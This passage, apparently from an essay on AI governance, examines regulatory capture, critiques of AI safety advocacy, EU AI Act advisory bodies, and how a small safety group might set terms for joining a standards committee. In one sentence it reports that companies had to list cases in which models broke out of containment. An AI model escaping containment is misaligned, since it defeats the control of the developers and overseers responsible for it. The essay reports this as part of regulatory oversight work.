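They first made a list of ways capture can happen. Seven experts met weekly for over ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They combined their notes with earlier research on capture, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and revised the list as they tried it out on articles. The final list has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in a company they oversee), market influence, elusion of law, and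 influence over knowledge and public debate.

They then applied the list to 100 news articles. They used 25 of these, from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, to check the list. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people labelled each article separately and settled their differences. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms across 89 of the articles. Nearly half the articles also contained a narrative that justified capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

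These numbers are weak evidence of how common capture is. The researchers had collected the forum articles because they were about capture, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The labels also required a lot of judgement. Before they discussed their answers, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they can't link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Many of the instances wouldn't count as capture under Wei and colleagues' test without further evidence. A company that exaggerates what its product can do, for example, hasn't necessarily changed a rule. The study is more useful as a checklist of 27 mechanisms that an organisation could go through before deciding whether to trust a committee.

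Citing Lee's 2025 work on tobacco control, Birhane and colleagues report calls to separate public from private interests and to write binding rules for meetings between governments and industry. They think these measures matter in AI because officials have moved between government and AI companies, held stakes in them, and repeated the industry's arguments. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty already requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Its guidelines advise officials to deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation.

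AI regulators can't keep companies out as completely as tobacco regulators can. A health ministry doesn't need a cigarette company's help to find out that smoking kills, but an institute that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer to provide it. A government could still require companies to hand over models and test results, and answer questions about them, without letting their staff draft the rules.

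This kind of separation is an argument against letting companies do the drafting, and public interest groups could still participate. The argument supports refusing to take part only where the companies can't be removed and the organisation would help make the arrangement look balanced. Birhane and colleagues don't recommend a general boycott. Their list of ways to resist capture includes civil society groups that advise on standards and others that go to court.

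### Tools that don't need a seat

An organisation that declines still has several ways to affect the rules.

| Tool | What it can produce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation | A court order that binds an agency or a company | The group needs a law to enforce and the right to sue, and cases take years |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Emails, minutes and drafts that public bodies hold | Agencies can refuse on several grounds, and the laws generally don't cover companies or private standards bodies |
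| Complaints | An inquiry by a regulator or ombudsman, at little cost | The regulator may decline to act, and an ombudsman usually can't give orders |
| Investigations | Evidence from journalists, lobbying registers, whistleblowers or tests of released systems | Outsiders can't test a model before release without the developer's help |
| Public campaigns | Attention from voters and politicians | Campaigns are better suited to simple demands than to technical clauses |

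Investigations, complaints and campaigns often work better together. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, obtained documents about tech companies' efforts to influence the AI Act. According to Birhane and colleagues, it concluded that years of pressure had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of the companies' main products. Findings like these can support a complaint, or give a campaign something more specific to object to than Big Tech in general.

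An outside group can also sue when its request is refused, and may win something that a committee seat would not have given it. In 2018 two non-profit groups asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which people normally had to buy. The Commission refused and the groups sued. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour, because the public has an interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law.

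On campaigns, Birhane and colleagues cite a review of climate activism by Thomas-Walters and colleagues, who found strong evidence that activism can shift public opinion and media coverage. They found only moderate evidence that it influences voting or how politicians communicate. These findings don't establish how such pressure affects the people negotiating inside a committee.

### Seeing the draft too late

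Supporters of taking part reasonably answer that outsiders rarely see a draft while they can still change it. The two non-profits won access to finished standards, more than five years after asking. Even a public consultation may come too early to help. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) describes commenting on the expert group's public draft in January. The consultation closed on 1 February, and Metzinger's timeline shows three more meetings for revisions before the group delivered its text in March. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wasn't a member, also worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines, but none of them survived. Klöver and Fanta, who learned about the red lines from members, observed that outsiders could hardly see the gaps and small wording changes that mattered most.

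Outsiders can avoid part of this problem by working before or after the drafting. If the legislature writes a ban on social scoring into the law, the ban doesn't depend on a technical committee. Bills and amendments are also usually public. Once a rule is in force, a group can complain about weak enforcement or sue, and drafters who expect a lawsuit may be more careful. The Australian consumer federation similarly influenced committees it hadn't joined, because the standards association knew the federation might cause trouble later.

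This works much less well for the details that legislators leave to others, such as an acceptable error rate or which dangerous capabilities a developer has to test for. Few people outside the committee will know that a stricter option existed, and it is hard to campaign about a number in an annex. Staying outside therefore makes more sense for an organisation that wants a ban or a new law than for one that wants a better test. Even an organisation campaigning for a ban will sometimes need a committee member to tell it what is in the draft, so it benefits if some other organisations take part.

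## The case that AI safety groups themselves help large AI companies

Some critics think that AI safety organisations' demands help the big AI companies. People who would take a committee seat and people who would refuse it both assume that the demands would constrain those companies. Free-market critics argue that safety rules protect large developers from smaller rivals. Other critics, some of whom work in AI safety, argue that safety research gives companies a way to put off binding rules. If either group is right, the organisation with eight staff could win every argument on its committee, or run a successful campaign from outside, and still leave the companies better off.

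### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named a pattern after two groups that favoured American laws banning the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists favoured them for religious reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because their legal competitors had to close for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet or approve of each other, and politicians could please both while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

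The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and accepts that many of them are "undoubtedly sincere". In its account, advocates talk to lawmakers who know little about AI and who come to see it mainly as a source of harms to be controlled. Large developers then supply the expertise for the details. They can favour requirements that cost their rivals more than themselves, and the public is less likely to object because the stated reason is safety.

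R Street thinks these developers have a strong motive because their lead is insecure. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

A safety rule can most easily help a big company by imposing fixed costs. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on audits and risk assessments. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half for a start-up that takes in $40 million. The start-up would probably close or sell itself to the bigger company, which might consider the removal of a competitor well worth $20 million.

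This criticism is harder to answer than an accusation of corruption, because a safety organisation that turns down company money and hires nobody from the industry could still be a "Baptist" in the "bootleggers and Baptists" sense, a group whose sincere support for regulation helps companies that profit from it.

### The charge against Anthropic

The critics' main target is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and often calls for AI regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. The tech news site The Decoder linked the dispute to Anthropic's support for a transparency law in California.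 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the criticism "perplexing".

Anthropic asked for much stricter rules in 2026. In June it proposed that the government should be able to block the release of frontier models, the most capable ones, if they failed independent safety tests. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for a federal law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list the main ones:

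- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits
- evaluators embedded inside the companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one
- government power to block training or releases

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, and he thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October he had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected it to eventually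 cover most of Silicon Valley.

Sacks preferred to let the companies slow down voluntarily and leave the rest to product liability, as Constantin described in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so a start-up doesn't have to pay for an audit in advance. But it works badly for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns. Amodei objected to voluntary restraint on the grounds that only a law can make every company comply.

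Some critics that autumn wanted regulation but distrusted the people proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was a fool to say no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

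The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. This concern is separate from the one about fixed costs. If the leading developers agree among themselves to slow down, they also agree to compete less, and they could keep their current ranking. A law could slow them down without any private agreement, though the company in first place might still like the result.

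### Safety research as a substitute for law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge worry that safety work could prevent binding rules. Both had positions at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

Yew and Judge build on an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that software can make the law easier to obey or break. The people who built file-sharing networks, for example, designed them to get around copyright law. Wu also described efforts to change the law itself, but associated these mainly with lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can also use safety techniques to change the law, and they call such techniques "mechanisms of change".

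Their main example is model evaluation, and the argument has roughly four steps:

1. A company makes a voluntary "if-then" commitment. If tests show that a model has reached some dangerous capability, the company will add particular safeguards.
2. The company describes the tests as rigorous. Outside evaluators and government institutes make them more credible by working on them too.
3. When legislators propose a binding rule, the company replies that the science of testing is still young, so a detailed law would be premature.
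4. Governments and funders then pay for better tests, which make the voluntary commitments look more like an adequate form of regulation.

So companies can treat the tests as good enough for their own commitments but too immature for a law. In a 2024 response to a California safety bill, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Yew and Judge compare the strategy to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn some land to stop a larger fire.

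Yew and Judge also argue that alignment techniques, which train models to behave as people intend, can make human oversight look unnecessary. In one such technique, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI system checks a model's answers against written principles. They cite a European Parliament document that described it as ensuring that the AI follows those principles, though no training method can guarantee this. Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use open-source releases to win exemptions. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final Act has an exemption for open-source systems.

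Yew and Judge don't argue that any of these techniques fail to make AI safer. Their evidence shows more clearly that companies make these arguments than that legislators acted on them. The open-source case comes closest to showing influence on legislators, since the Act included part of what Google requested. But open-source developers outside the big companies also wanted an exemption, and the one in the Act doesn't cover high-risk systems or banned uses.

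Their argument is still awkward for a safety organisation that evaluates models. If it calls its tests reliable, a company can cite them in favour of voluntary commitments, and if it calls them unreliable, a company can cite that as a reason to wait. Adjusting the science to avoid either problem would be dishonest, but the organisation can say which rules depend on good tests. A law that bans every model above a certain score needs an accurate test, but a law that requires companies to report serious incidents or let outsiders test their models doesn't, and such a law would help researchers improve the tests.

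Some safety researchers already argue against waiting for more evidence before acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is irreplaceable in policymaking, but warn that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it. Yew and Judge took the word "backburning" from Casper, so at least part of this critique is a disagreement among people who work on AI safety.

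### Metcalf on the remedies

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) argues that the whole field has enormous potential for capture. AI is complex, a few large firms hold much of the power, and the high stakes give those firms more reason to spend money on influence. Like R Street, Metcalf expects captured safety rules to entrench these firms at the expense of smaller developers and the public. Surveys found that between 62% and 79% of people support AI regulation, but public support doesn't determine who writes the details.

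Metcalf also reviews several proposed remedies and finds them insufficient. One is the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), in which a government sets the goals and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must buy oversight from one of them. Competition is supposed to make these regulators quicker and more inventive than a government agency, but a company that can choose its regulator may choose a lenient one. To notice this, the government would need much of the expertise it was relying on the private regulators to provide. Companies can also still lobby the officials who grant the licences. Jack Clark, whom Sacks attacked five years later, worked at OpenAI when he made the proposal.

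*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar plan, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Companies could choose to have a government-approved private body certify them, and in return would get protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do. R Street wants to rely even more on private governance and gives credit-rating agencies as an example of how it can work. Yew and Judge use the same agencies as a warning, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to give good ratings.

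Companies can influence both public and private rules, so the risk of capture doesn't settle which kind AI needs. A critic who cites that risk against a safety law has to compare the law, including any influence companies gain over it, with what would happen without the law.

### Benefit, cause and harm

Critics who say safety groups help large companies usually claim that the companies benefit from a rule, that the companies caused it, and that it is bad for the public. Under Wei and colleagues' test, capture requires only the last two, so a company can benefit from a rule without there being capture.

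*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a company that produces a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Regulation that targets both well can leave both better off. Weak regulation aimed mainly at the specialist can lead to less investment in safety than no regulation at all. In this model, a rule can benefit the companies without harming safety, but its effects depend heavily on which companies it covers.

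The claims also come apart in real cases.

| Case | Do companies benefit? | Did companies cause it? | Is it bad for the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's open-source exemption | Yes, if they release open models | Partly, since Google asked for it, but so did others | Disputed, because open models help small developers but are harder to control |
| The voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 | Yes, if they would otherwise have faced a law | Partly, but the president also opposed regulation | Yes, if a better law was achievable |
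| Amodei's November plan | Perhaps, depending on whom it exempts | Anthropic proposed it, but no law has followed | Unknown, because the details would decide |

Sacks's charge against the November plan is a prediction, because no rule yet exists that Anthropic could have captured. If Congress passes a law with the 10²⁵ threshold and that threshold turns out to come from a company's draft, critics will have good evidence that the company caused that clause, but they will still need to show that another threshold would have been better.

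### Which rules the companies support

For several years many large developers opposed safety rules, which they should generally have supported if the rules protected them. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* counted thirty lobbyists at Meta, which opposed regulation, and IBM had said that about ten of its lobbyists worked on AI full-time. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought the California bill that Amodei commented on in 2024, although it applied only to the largest companies and a very narrow class of models. AI Now is a critic of the industry and has no reason to flatter it. This history fits Yew and Judge's argument much better than R Street's, because the companies cooperated with voluntary testing and then resisted a law.

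The events of 2026 fit R Street's argument better than the earlier history did. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Amodei's request for binding law fits poorly with Yew and Judge's theory, since only two years earlier he had argued against detailed legislation on the grounds that the science was immature. He may have changed his mind as the models improved. Supporting a law in general terms also carries little risk while it is unlikely to pass, so his position on an actual bill will be better evidence than either essay.

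Sacks's own arguments seem to conflict. In July 2026 he cited Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to argue that China would catch up while the United States built approval gates. If he is right, the gates would be a poor way to protect Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers as well as American start-ups. Both arguments could be true if the rules stopped only the start-ups, but the protection would then be worth much less to Anthropic.

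Amodei's main defence is that the rules Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) reported that the exemptions depend on revenue or spending on training. If a rule exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, the hypothetical start-up with $40 million pays nothing, while its large rival still pays $20 million. A company that only wanted protection from competition wouldn't ask for that exemption.

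A threshold based on computing operations is less reliable, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $40 million and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same run costs $10 million, and many more companies can afford to reach the threshold. Ball objects to fixed frontier thresholds for this reason, and he thinks they will eventually cover firms that can't comply. Training methods also improve, so developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations. The same threshold can then cover harmless models from small firms and miss dangerous ones. Ball would rather regulate the frontier companies than individual models. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he adds that an agency with a narrow task has reasons to extend it, so even a well-designed exemption may not last.

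### How safety advocates reply

Safety advocates can reply that they already know about capture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this in response to *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and complained that the post didn't address the case for regulating extreme risks. Knowing about capture doesn't prevent it, but Kokotajlo is right that a general argument about bad regulation can't show how dangerous AI is.

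They can also point to their sincerity. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that even Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. Sincerity answers Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering, but not Yandle's argument, in which the Baptists are sincere too.

A better reply is that the theory applies equally to opponents of regulation. Transformer describes how the investor Marc Andreessen spent millions on campaigns against AI rules while his firm held a large portfolio of AI companies. People who sincerely believe in innovation can be his Baptists. Safety advocates also don't simply repeat what Anthropic tells them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, went through Amodei's plan principle by principle in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) and complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn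 out well without really arguing for it.

The charge is hardest to answer where safety organisations want fewer exemptions than the companies do. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards. Strict rules for such models would take cheap alternatives off the market and help companies that sell access to closed models. The rules could still be right if the models are dangerous enough, but a safety organisation that supports them should expect to help some large companies and be able to explain why the danger justifies it.

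Both kinds of critic also have reason to worry about laws that copy what the leading companies already do. Anthropic said in 2023 that its voluntary safety policy would not change current uses of Claude. A law with the same content could still have been useful, because a company can drop a voluntary policy at any time. But a safety organisation that helps write such a law should check whether it requires the largest developers to do anything new.

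## The case for taking part under fixed conditions

Supporters of a middle position think that whether a committee is worth joining depends on its terms, above all whether members may criticise it in public. They want an organisation to write down the terms it needs before it answers the invitation, and to decline if it can't get them.

The main reason to set conditions early is that the organisation has nothing to lose yet. A year later, its representative will know the other members, will have spent weeks on the draft, and will probably find reasons to stay. Asking is also an easy test. If an organisation writes to ask whether it can publish its disagreements and is refused, it has learned something important with little effort.

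When Metzinger took on the red lines in the Commission's expert group, he could have announced that he would resign if the group removed them. The industry members would then at least have known the consequence before they decided. They might still have removed the red lines, but his departure would have been harder to present as a sudden change of mind.

### Terms an organisation can set for itself

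The most important term is the right to publish dissent, and the committee has to agree to it. A committee can have good reasons to keep drafts confidential, since members may not suggest half-formed ideas if a journalist could print them. But the organisation can keep drafts secret and still publish its own position, along with its objections to any text the committee releases.

An organisation should declare a purpose specific enough that others can tell whether it has been met. "Promoting safety" is too vague, because taking part in any committee on safety would satisfy it. "Getting the standard to require outside testing" is better, because readers can check the final text for that requirement.

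A review date works best if the organisation leaves after six months unless its board votes to continue, because somebody then has to argue that the work is worth it. If leaving requires a vote instead, the representative can keep attending just because nobody raises the subject.

An organisation should state its grounds for leaving as events that an outsider could recognise. One that promises to leave "if the process stops being meaningful" can always argue that the process still has some meaning. A specific condition, such as the chair refusing to discuss a particular clause before the public consultation, is harder to explain away.

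Capping the share of income an organisation takes from any one funder makes the other terms easier to keep. If the cap is 20% and a funder withdraws because it objects to a resignation, the organisation has to make cuts but doesn't have to close. The organisation should count funders that depend on the same company as one, because their money can stop at the same time.

Finally, the organisation can use separate staff for negotiation and criticism. One person attends the committee and reads its drafts, while a colleague who never sees the drafts writes about the committee from public material. This makes it much easier to show that a published criticism didn't come from a confidential document. The critic also doesn't have to face the people they criticised at the next meeting. In a very small organisation the separation is imperfect, because the same director supervises both people. AEF-1,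 a standard for third-party evaluators, is similarly meant to secure independence by fixing terms before the work starts.

### Being able to leave

The weak point of this position is that conditions bind only if the organisation can afford to leave. The board that wrote the conditions can also waive them. Publishing them helps a little, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing, but that embarrassment is easier to bear than the layoffs that leaving could require.

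Suppose an organisation receives $300,000 of its $1 million budget as a grant for committee work and uses it to hire two people. The committee then breaks one of the organisation's conditions for taking part. If the organisation leaves, it loses the grant and probably both employees. Its director will be strongly tempted to decide that the committee hasn't quite broken the condition, and may sincerely believe it. An organisation with enough savings to cover a year, or a funder who will pay for the same people to work elsewhere, can judge more honestly whether its conditions have been met.

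Gradual changes are also hard to deal with. A drafting group might change "must test" to "should test" in March and to "should test where feasible" in June. Neither change alone would seem worth resigning over, but together they remove the requirement. The organisation can guard against this by comparing each draft with the text it originally wanted rather than with the previous draft.

A committee that could easily replace a small safety group may ignore even a credible threat to leave. The group's conditions then protect its reputation without improving the standard. Several groups can avoid this problem by asking for the same terms. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civil society's rights, tried this with the AI Act's Advisory Forum. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (ECNL, 2026) describes how ECNL sent the Commission recommendations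 for the forum's rules of procedure on behalf of a group of human rights organisations and researchers.

### Balance rules in the United States

Small organisations would need less bargaining power if governments guaranteed decent terms for everyone. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 tries to do this for most committees that advise the president or a federal agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* lists the Act's main requirements as transparency, open meetings and balanced membership. A committee's members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in the skills the task requires.

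Courts have sometimes enforced this rule. In 2020 a federal judge ordered a presidential commission on law enforcement to stop work and release nothing until it complied with the Act. The government had hardly tried to argue that the commission's membership was balanced.

A bigger test began in June 2025, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed new ones. Medical organisations and patients sued. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the appointments in March 2026 after finding that the new committee was probably not fairly balanced. He wrote that only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have "any meaningful experience in vaccines" (quoted in California Insider's *Judge blocks appointees to RFK Jr.’s vaccine panel*).

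The victory didn't produce a balanced committee, at least not quickly. At an appeal hearing in October, a government lawyer said the committee couldn't meet because the courts might block any new appointments too. The government wanted the appeals court to cancel the order (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One of the appeal judges said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). A lawsuit can stop an unbalanced committee from giving advice, but a judge won't normally choose better members.

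Other courts have refused to apply the rule. In *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (Smith, 2008), a federal appeals court covering the western states held that judges couldn't review whether trade advisory committees were balanced, because the law gave them no standard to apply. An AI safety organisation might therefore win in Boston with an argument that would fail in San Francisco. It would also have to show that the committee's work affects it directly, which is probably easier for a doctors' association than for a research group worried about future models.

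The Act has gaps as well. The legal guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act* cites a 2005 ruling that people count as members only if they have a vote, or a veto where the committee decides by consensus. Company staff with neither could therefore attend every meeting of an official committee without affecting its formal balance. In another case, the Environmental Protection Agency paid a consultant to convene a panel and kept the right to approve its members, but the court held that the Act didn't apply. A private standards committee would probably fall outside the Act too, since no agency sets it up.

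### Paying groups to take part

Balance rules don't help a group that can't afford to attend. In California, a group that represents utility customers can intervene in a case before the state's Public Utilities Commission, for example to oppose a rise in electricity prices, and then claim its costs. It has to show that taking part without payment would cause it significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. It can meet the second test if the commission adopted one of its factual, legal or policy arguments, even in part.

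The commission sets the award, using market rates for lawyers and experts with similar experience. The utility pays it and can recover the money through customers' bills. The utility therefore funds its own critic but can't cut the critic's budget, which makes this arrangement much better than a voluntary grant.

The programme dates from the 1980s and has helped to sustain specialist groups such as The Utility Reform Network, which has intervened in utility cases for decades. It suits established groups best, because a group has to pay its staff until the case ends and the commission approves its claim, and a new group may not survive that long. Approval has often taken longer than the 75 days the law allows.

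The contribution test also makes a group partly dependent on the regulator. A group that keeps making arguments the commission dislikes risks not getting paid, so it has a reason to ask for things the commission might accept. The test keeps out time-wasters, but it might also discourage a group from warning about a risk that officials don't yet take seriously. An AI regulator that copied the programme could reduce both problems by paying part of the cost in advance and rewarding useful evidence even when it rejects the conclusion.

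### Europe's panel and forum

The AI Act has two advisory bodies that control company influence in different ways. The scientific panel excludes people with close ties to AI companies, while the Advisory Forum includes companies and tries to balance their influence.

The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can have up to 60 experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider as employees during their two-year terms, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish declarations of interest that include relevant facts about close family members. They also sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests.

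The panel can do more than answer questions. If at least a third of its members agree (20 on a full panel), the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company. A simple majority (31) can send the office a "qualified alert" about a risk. But the AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act on either, and only the task's leader and up to two colleagues see any documents it obtains. This arrangement comes closer than most committee seats to Ayres and Braithwaite's first power, access to the regulator's information, but it doesn't let the panel take a company to court.

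In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted stricter rules and objected to the Act's plan to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety, who wrote that such a conflict "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." It also warned that companies could challenge decisions in court if the panel wasn't impartial. If there weren't enough experts without conflicts, it suggested putting those with conflicts on the forum instead.

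Most of the 60 experts appointed in June 2026 work in academia, according to the European Commission. The regulation's ban covers an expert's own job and contracts during the term. It doesn't mention past jobs or the contracts of an expert's employer. The panel includes Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for developers. Neither tie breaks the rule, and both men know things about these companies that few professors do. A complete ban on such ties would make the panel easier to defend in court but probably worse at asking technical questions.

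After a special meeting in October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of models, the panel made its first known contribution by helping the AI Office decide what to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to list every case in which a model broke out of containment and explain what they had changed. Independent experts are useful for this work because a company can answer a badly chosen question honestly and still reveal very little.

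The Commission chose the Advisory Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and within the commercial group between small and larger companies. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for new standards, so members can influence what the standards bodies have to cover before drafting begins.

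Only 36 members represent organisations registered as non-profits, and ECNL complained that groups advancing rights and the public interest had a fifth of the seats. The Commission may still have followed the balance rule, because academics also count as non-commercial. The rule therefore does little to guarantee seats for any particular kind of group.

The delay did more obvious damage. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't set up the forum until June 2026. In the meantime it worked without the forum's advice on guidelines for high-risk systems and on the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act. In April, more than 35 organisations and researchers complained in a letter to the head of the AI Office (ECNL, 2026). A balanced membership also doesn't guarantee the forum control of its own agenda. When the forum met in November and adopted its rules of procedure,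 the AI Office presented the topics on which it wanted advice and asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

*For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024), by the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, argues that being allowed into standards committees is different from participating effectively. It calls for more public funding and the right to chair technical committees. It would also let the Commission give additional civil society groups free access to the work on a particular standard, provided they contribute actively. Some questions, such as the meaning of fundamental rights, would be kept out of these standards entirely.

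Wei and colleagues propose broader changes. Governments and civil society need money and technical staff so that they rely less on companies' expertise, and universities, think tanks and auditors need independent funding. Public advocates and independent reviews of rules could catch bad drafts, and reporting requirements could help regulators check what companies tell them. One interviewee thought that outsiders most need access before officials have written a proposal, because officials decide how to frame the problem at that stage. Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough, and one expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. Wei and colleagues also warn that consulting more people can slow policy down, which is a problem when AI changes this quickly.

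### A five-person organisation gets an invitation

Suppose a private body is writing a standard for testing AI models and invites a safety organisation with five staff to join its committee, which has 40 company members. The organisation would have no vote, and a confidentiality rule forbids members from discussing the work in public. The numbers in this example are invented.

It first estimates the staff time for a year:

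- 12 days for monthly meetings
- 24 days to prepare for them
- 11 days for weekly drafting calls of two hours
- 18 days to comment on three drafts
- 5 days to brief colleagues and allies

The total is 70 days. If each person works 220 days a year, that is about a third of one person's time, or 6% of the organisation's.

The organisation then looks for a clause it could change. The draft requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities once, before release. The organisation's research shows that a model can become much more capable when a developer later gives it new tools, so the organisation wants the standard to require another test after any change of this kind. This is a realistic target, because the organisation has evidence that the companies lack, and the clause would require something new of the largest developers.

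The organisation replies with a letter containing these terms:

1. It may publish its own views, and its disagreement with any text the committee releases, at any time. It will keep drafts and other members' remarks confidential.
2. The committee will discuss the retesting clause within four months and give reasons in writing if it rejects it.
3. Whenever the committee names the organisation as a participant, it will add that the organisation has no vote.
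4. The organisation will leave after six months unless its own board votes to continue.
5. It will leave sooner if the committee refuses to discuss the clause, presents it as a supporter of the text, or tries to stop it from publishing.
6. It will take no money from any committee member during the work or for a year afterwards.

A foundation also offers it $150,000, a fifth of its annual budget, for committee work. It accepts only after the foundation agrees that the money can pay for work on testing rules inside or outside the committee, because otherwise the fifth term would be very expensive to keep.

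To decide which terms it can give up, the organisation values the retesting clause at 100 points. It thinks it has a 15% chance of getting the clause if the committee accepts all its terms. If it fails, its name will make a weak standard look better. It puts this harm at 3 points if it can criticise the result and 15 if it has to stay silent. If it instead spent the 70 days briefing national delegations and publishing its research, it would have a 5% chance of getting the clause, so that option is worth 5 points.

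| Committee's answer | Chance of getting the clause | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the terms | 15% | 15 − (0.85 × 3) = about 12 |
| Refuses to give written reasons | 12% | 12 − (0.88 × 3) = about 9 |
| Refuses to promise a discussion by month four | 10% | 10 − (0.90 × 3) = about 7 |
| Refuses the right to publish dissent | 15% | 15 − (0.85 × 15) = about 2 |
| The organisation stays outside | 5% | 5 |

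The organisation can give up the written reasons or the early discussion and still do better by taking part than by staying outside. It should decline to take part if the committee refuses to let it publish dissent, even though that refusal wouldn't change its chance of getting the clause it wants.

If silence would do less than about 12 points of harm, perhaps because hardly anyone has heard of the organisation, a silent seat would be better than none. The organisation could also be overestimating the clause's chance of success. If that chance is below about 8%, the organisation should decline even if the committee accepts every term.

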